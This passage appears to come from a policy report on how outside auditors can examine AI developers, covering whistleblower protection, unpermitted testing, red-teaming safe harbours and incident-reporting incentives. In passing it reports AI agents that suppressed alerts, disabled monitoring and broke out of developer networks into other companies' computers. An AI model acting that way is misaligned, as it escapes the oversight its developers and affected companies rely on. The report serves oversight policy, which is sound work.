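Korbak's case also shows how the law treats contact with auditors. He says OpenAI told him it fired him for talking to METR. If that was the reason, SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably not apply, because METR is not on the list. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. SB 53 might protect him if he gave those warnings to managers and reasonably believed that they revealed a specific danger of catastrophe.

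Auditors can reduce this risk through their contract with the developer. In it, the developer could name the staff who may speak to the auditor, list the subjects they may discuss, and promise not to discipline them for honest answers on those subjects. A company worried about leaks should want this too, since its staff would know what they may and may not discuss.

### Testing a product without asking

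Menin carried out a small audit of Grok herself. She told the hearing that it had taken seconds to produce a sexualised image with her face, and that it offered to make the image more sexual. She did not need SpaceX's agreement to do this, and the result contradicted the company's testimony more directly than any document she might have requested.

A professional auditor who does the same thing on a larger scale will probably break the terms of use. OpenAI's 2024 terms, for example, forbade users to bypass its safety measures. That September, the company warned some people who had asked its o1 model about its hidden reasoning that they could lose access. A developer's easiest response is to close the auditor's account, as Facebook did in 2021 to New York University researchers studying political advertising on its site.

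A company can also sue. In 2023 X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts from its social network to study hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that X was trying to punish the group for what it had said. But the nonprofit had to defend itself for eight months, and a small auditor might not be able to afford such a legal defense.

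Criminal charges are less likely than they once were. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge held that researchers who planned to use fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination would not commit a computer crime merely by breaking the sites' terms. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy is about security flaws, and it is unclear whether it covers someone who tests whether a model deceives its users.

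In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and responsibly report what they find. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to close their accounts for this work. Because attackers could pretend to be researchers, the paper suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for applicants, or that developers could at least offer a fair appeal.

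The researchers say OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to academic work on model safety after seeing a draft, although they found the scope of the protection unclear. Developers also invite outsiders to attack their models for prize money, but may then control what those outsiders can say. OpenAI's 2025 contest to break GPT-5's biological safeguards offered up to $25,000 to approved applicants, who had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

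Testing without the developer's permission can start the day an auditor decides to do it, and can take from an hour to a few weeks. The auditor gets only black-box access to products on sale, and no access to internal models or company records. A safe harbour for testers would not extend this access.

Outsiders can sometimes get information about an AI agent without the developer's agreement if the agent leaves the developer's network. Reuters reports that AI companies disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them. An agent that breaks into another company's computers can also leave traces in that company's logs. An auditor could ask the hacked company for those logs and learn something about an unreleased model without asking the developer.

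### Whether compulsion makes companies hide more

Developers could respond to these laws by writing less down. California's complaint gives them a reason to, because it uses OpenAI's own publications against the company. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research suggesting that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta cited both, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Lawyers at rival companies might well advise against publishing similar research.

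The reporting rules give developers an incentive not to look for incidents, much like the incentive not to test. California's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, and New York's from the day it knows enough to suspect one. Suppose two developers each have 80 incidents, and one monitors all of its agents while the other monitors a quarter of them. The first might discover all 80 and the second 20. The careless developer would then have less to report and would look safer. A duty to report doesn't remove this incentive unless developers also have a duty to look for incidents.

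SB 53 requires developers to keep the text they redact, but not to log what their agents do. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, similarly argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill would partly meet this objection, since its auditors would judge whether a developer's monitoring was adequate as well as read its findings.

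Companies forced to disclose information also tend to share the minimum. SpaceX's testimony and California's complaint about stonewalling both fit this pattern. A subpoena is unlikely to produce the help that Anthropic's staff gave METR over 11 weeks.

Companies often cooperate voluntarily only when they could be forced to. Four companies accepted the New York council's invitation after Menin threatened subpoenas, and the fifth agreed two days after the council threatened to go to court. The White House accord, which had no penalties, specified almost nothing about audits. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, a group that wants to slow AI development, told CBS News that the companies "probably aren't going to do it without the government stepping in".

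It is unclear how much the threat of legal compulsion influenced the audits of 2026. METR began working at Anthropic in August, before the Commission's questions or California's subpoena. OpenAI announced its four pilots on the day California sued it, but it had been negotiating with the auditors for weeks. However, both companies were already subject to SB 53 and knew that stricter laws might follow. There are no similar developers without this threat to compare them with, so nobody can say how much access they would have given without it.

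Governments can weaken the incentive to hide incidents by treating those reported promptly more leniently than those concealed. The United States has done this in aviation since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. SB 53 and the RAISE Act offer AI developers nothing comparable, so reporting an incident on time does not protect a developer from a lawsuit over the incident.
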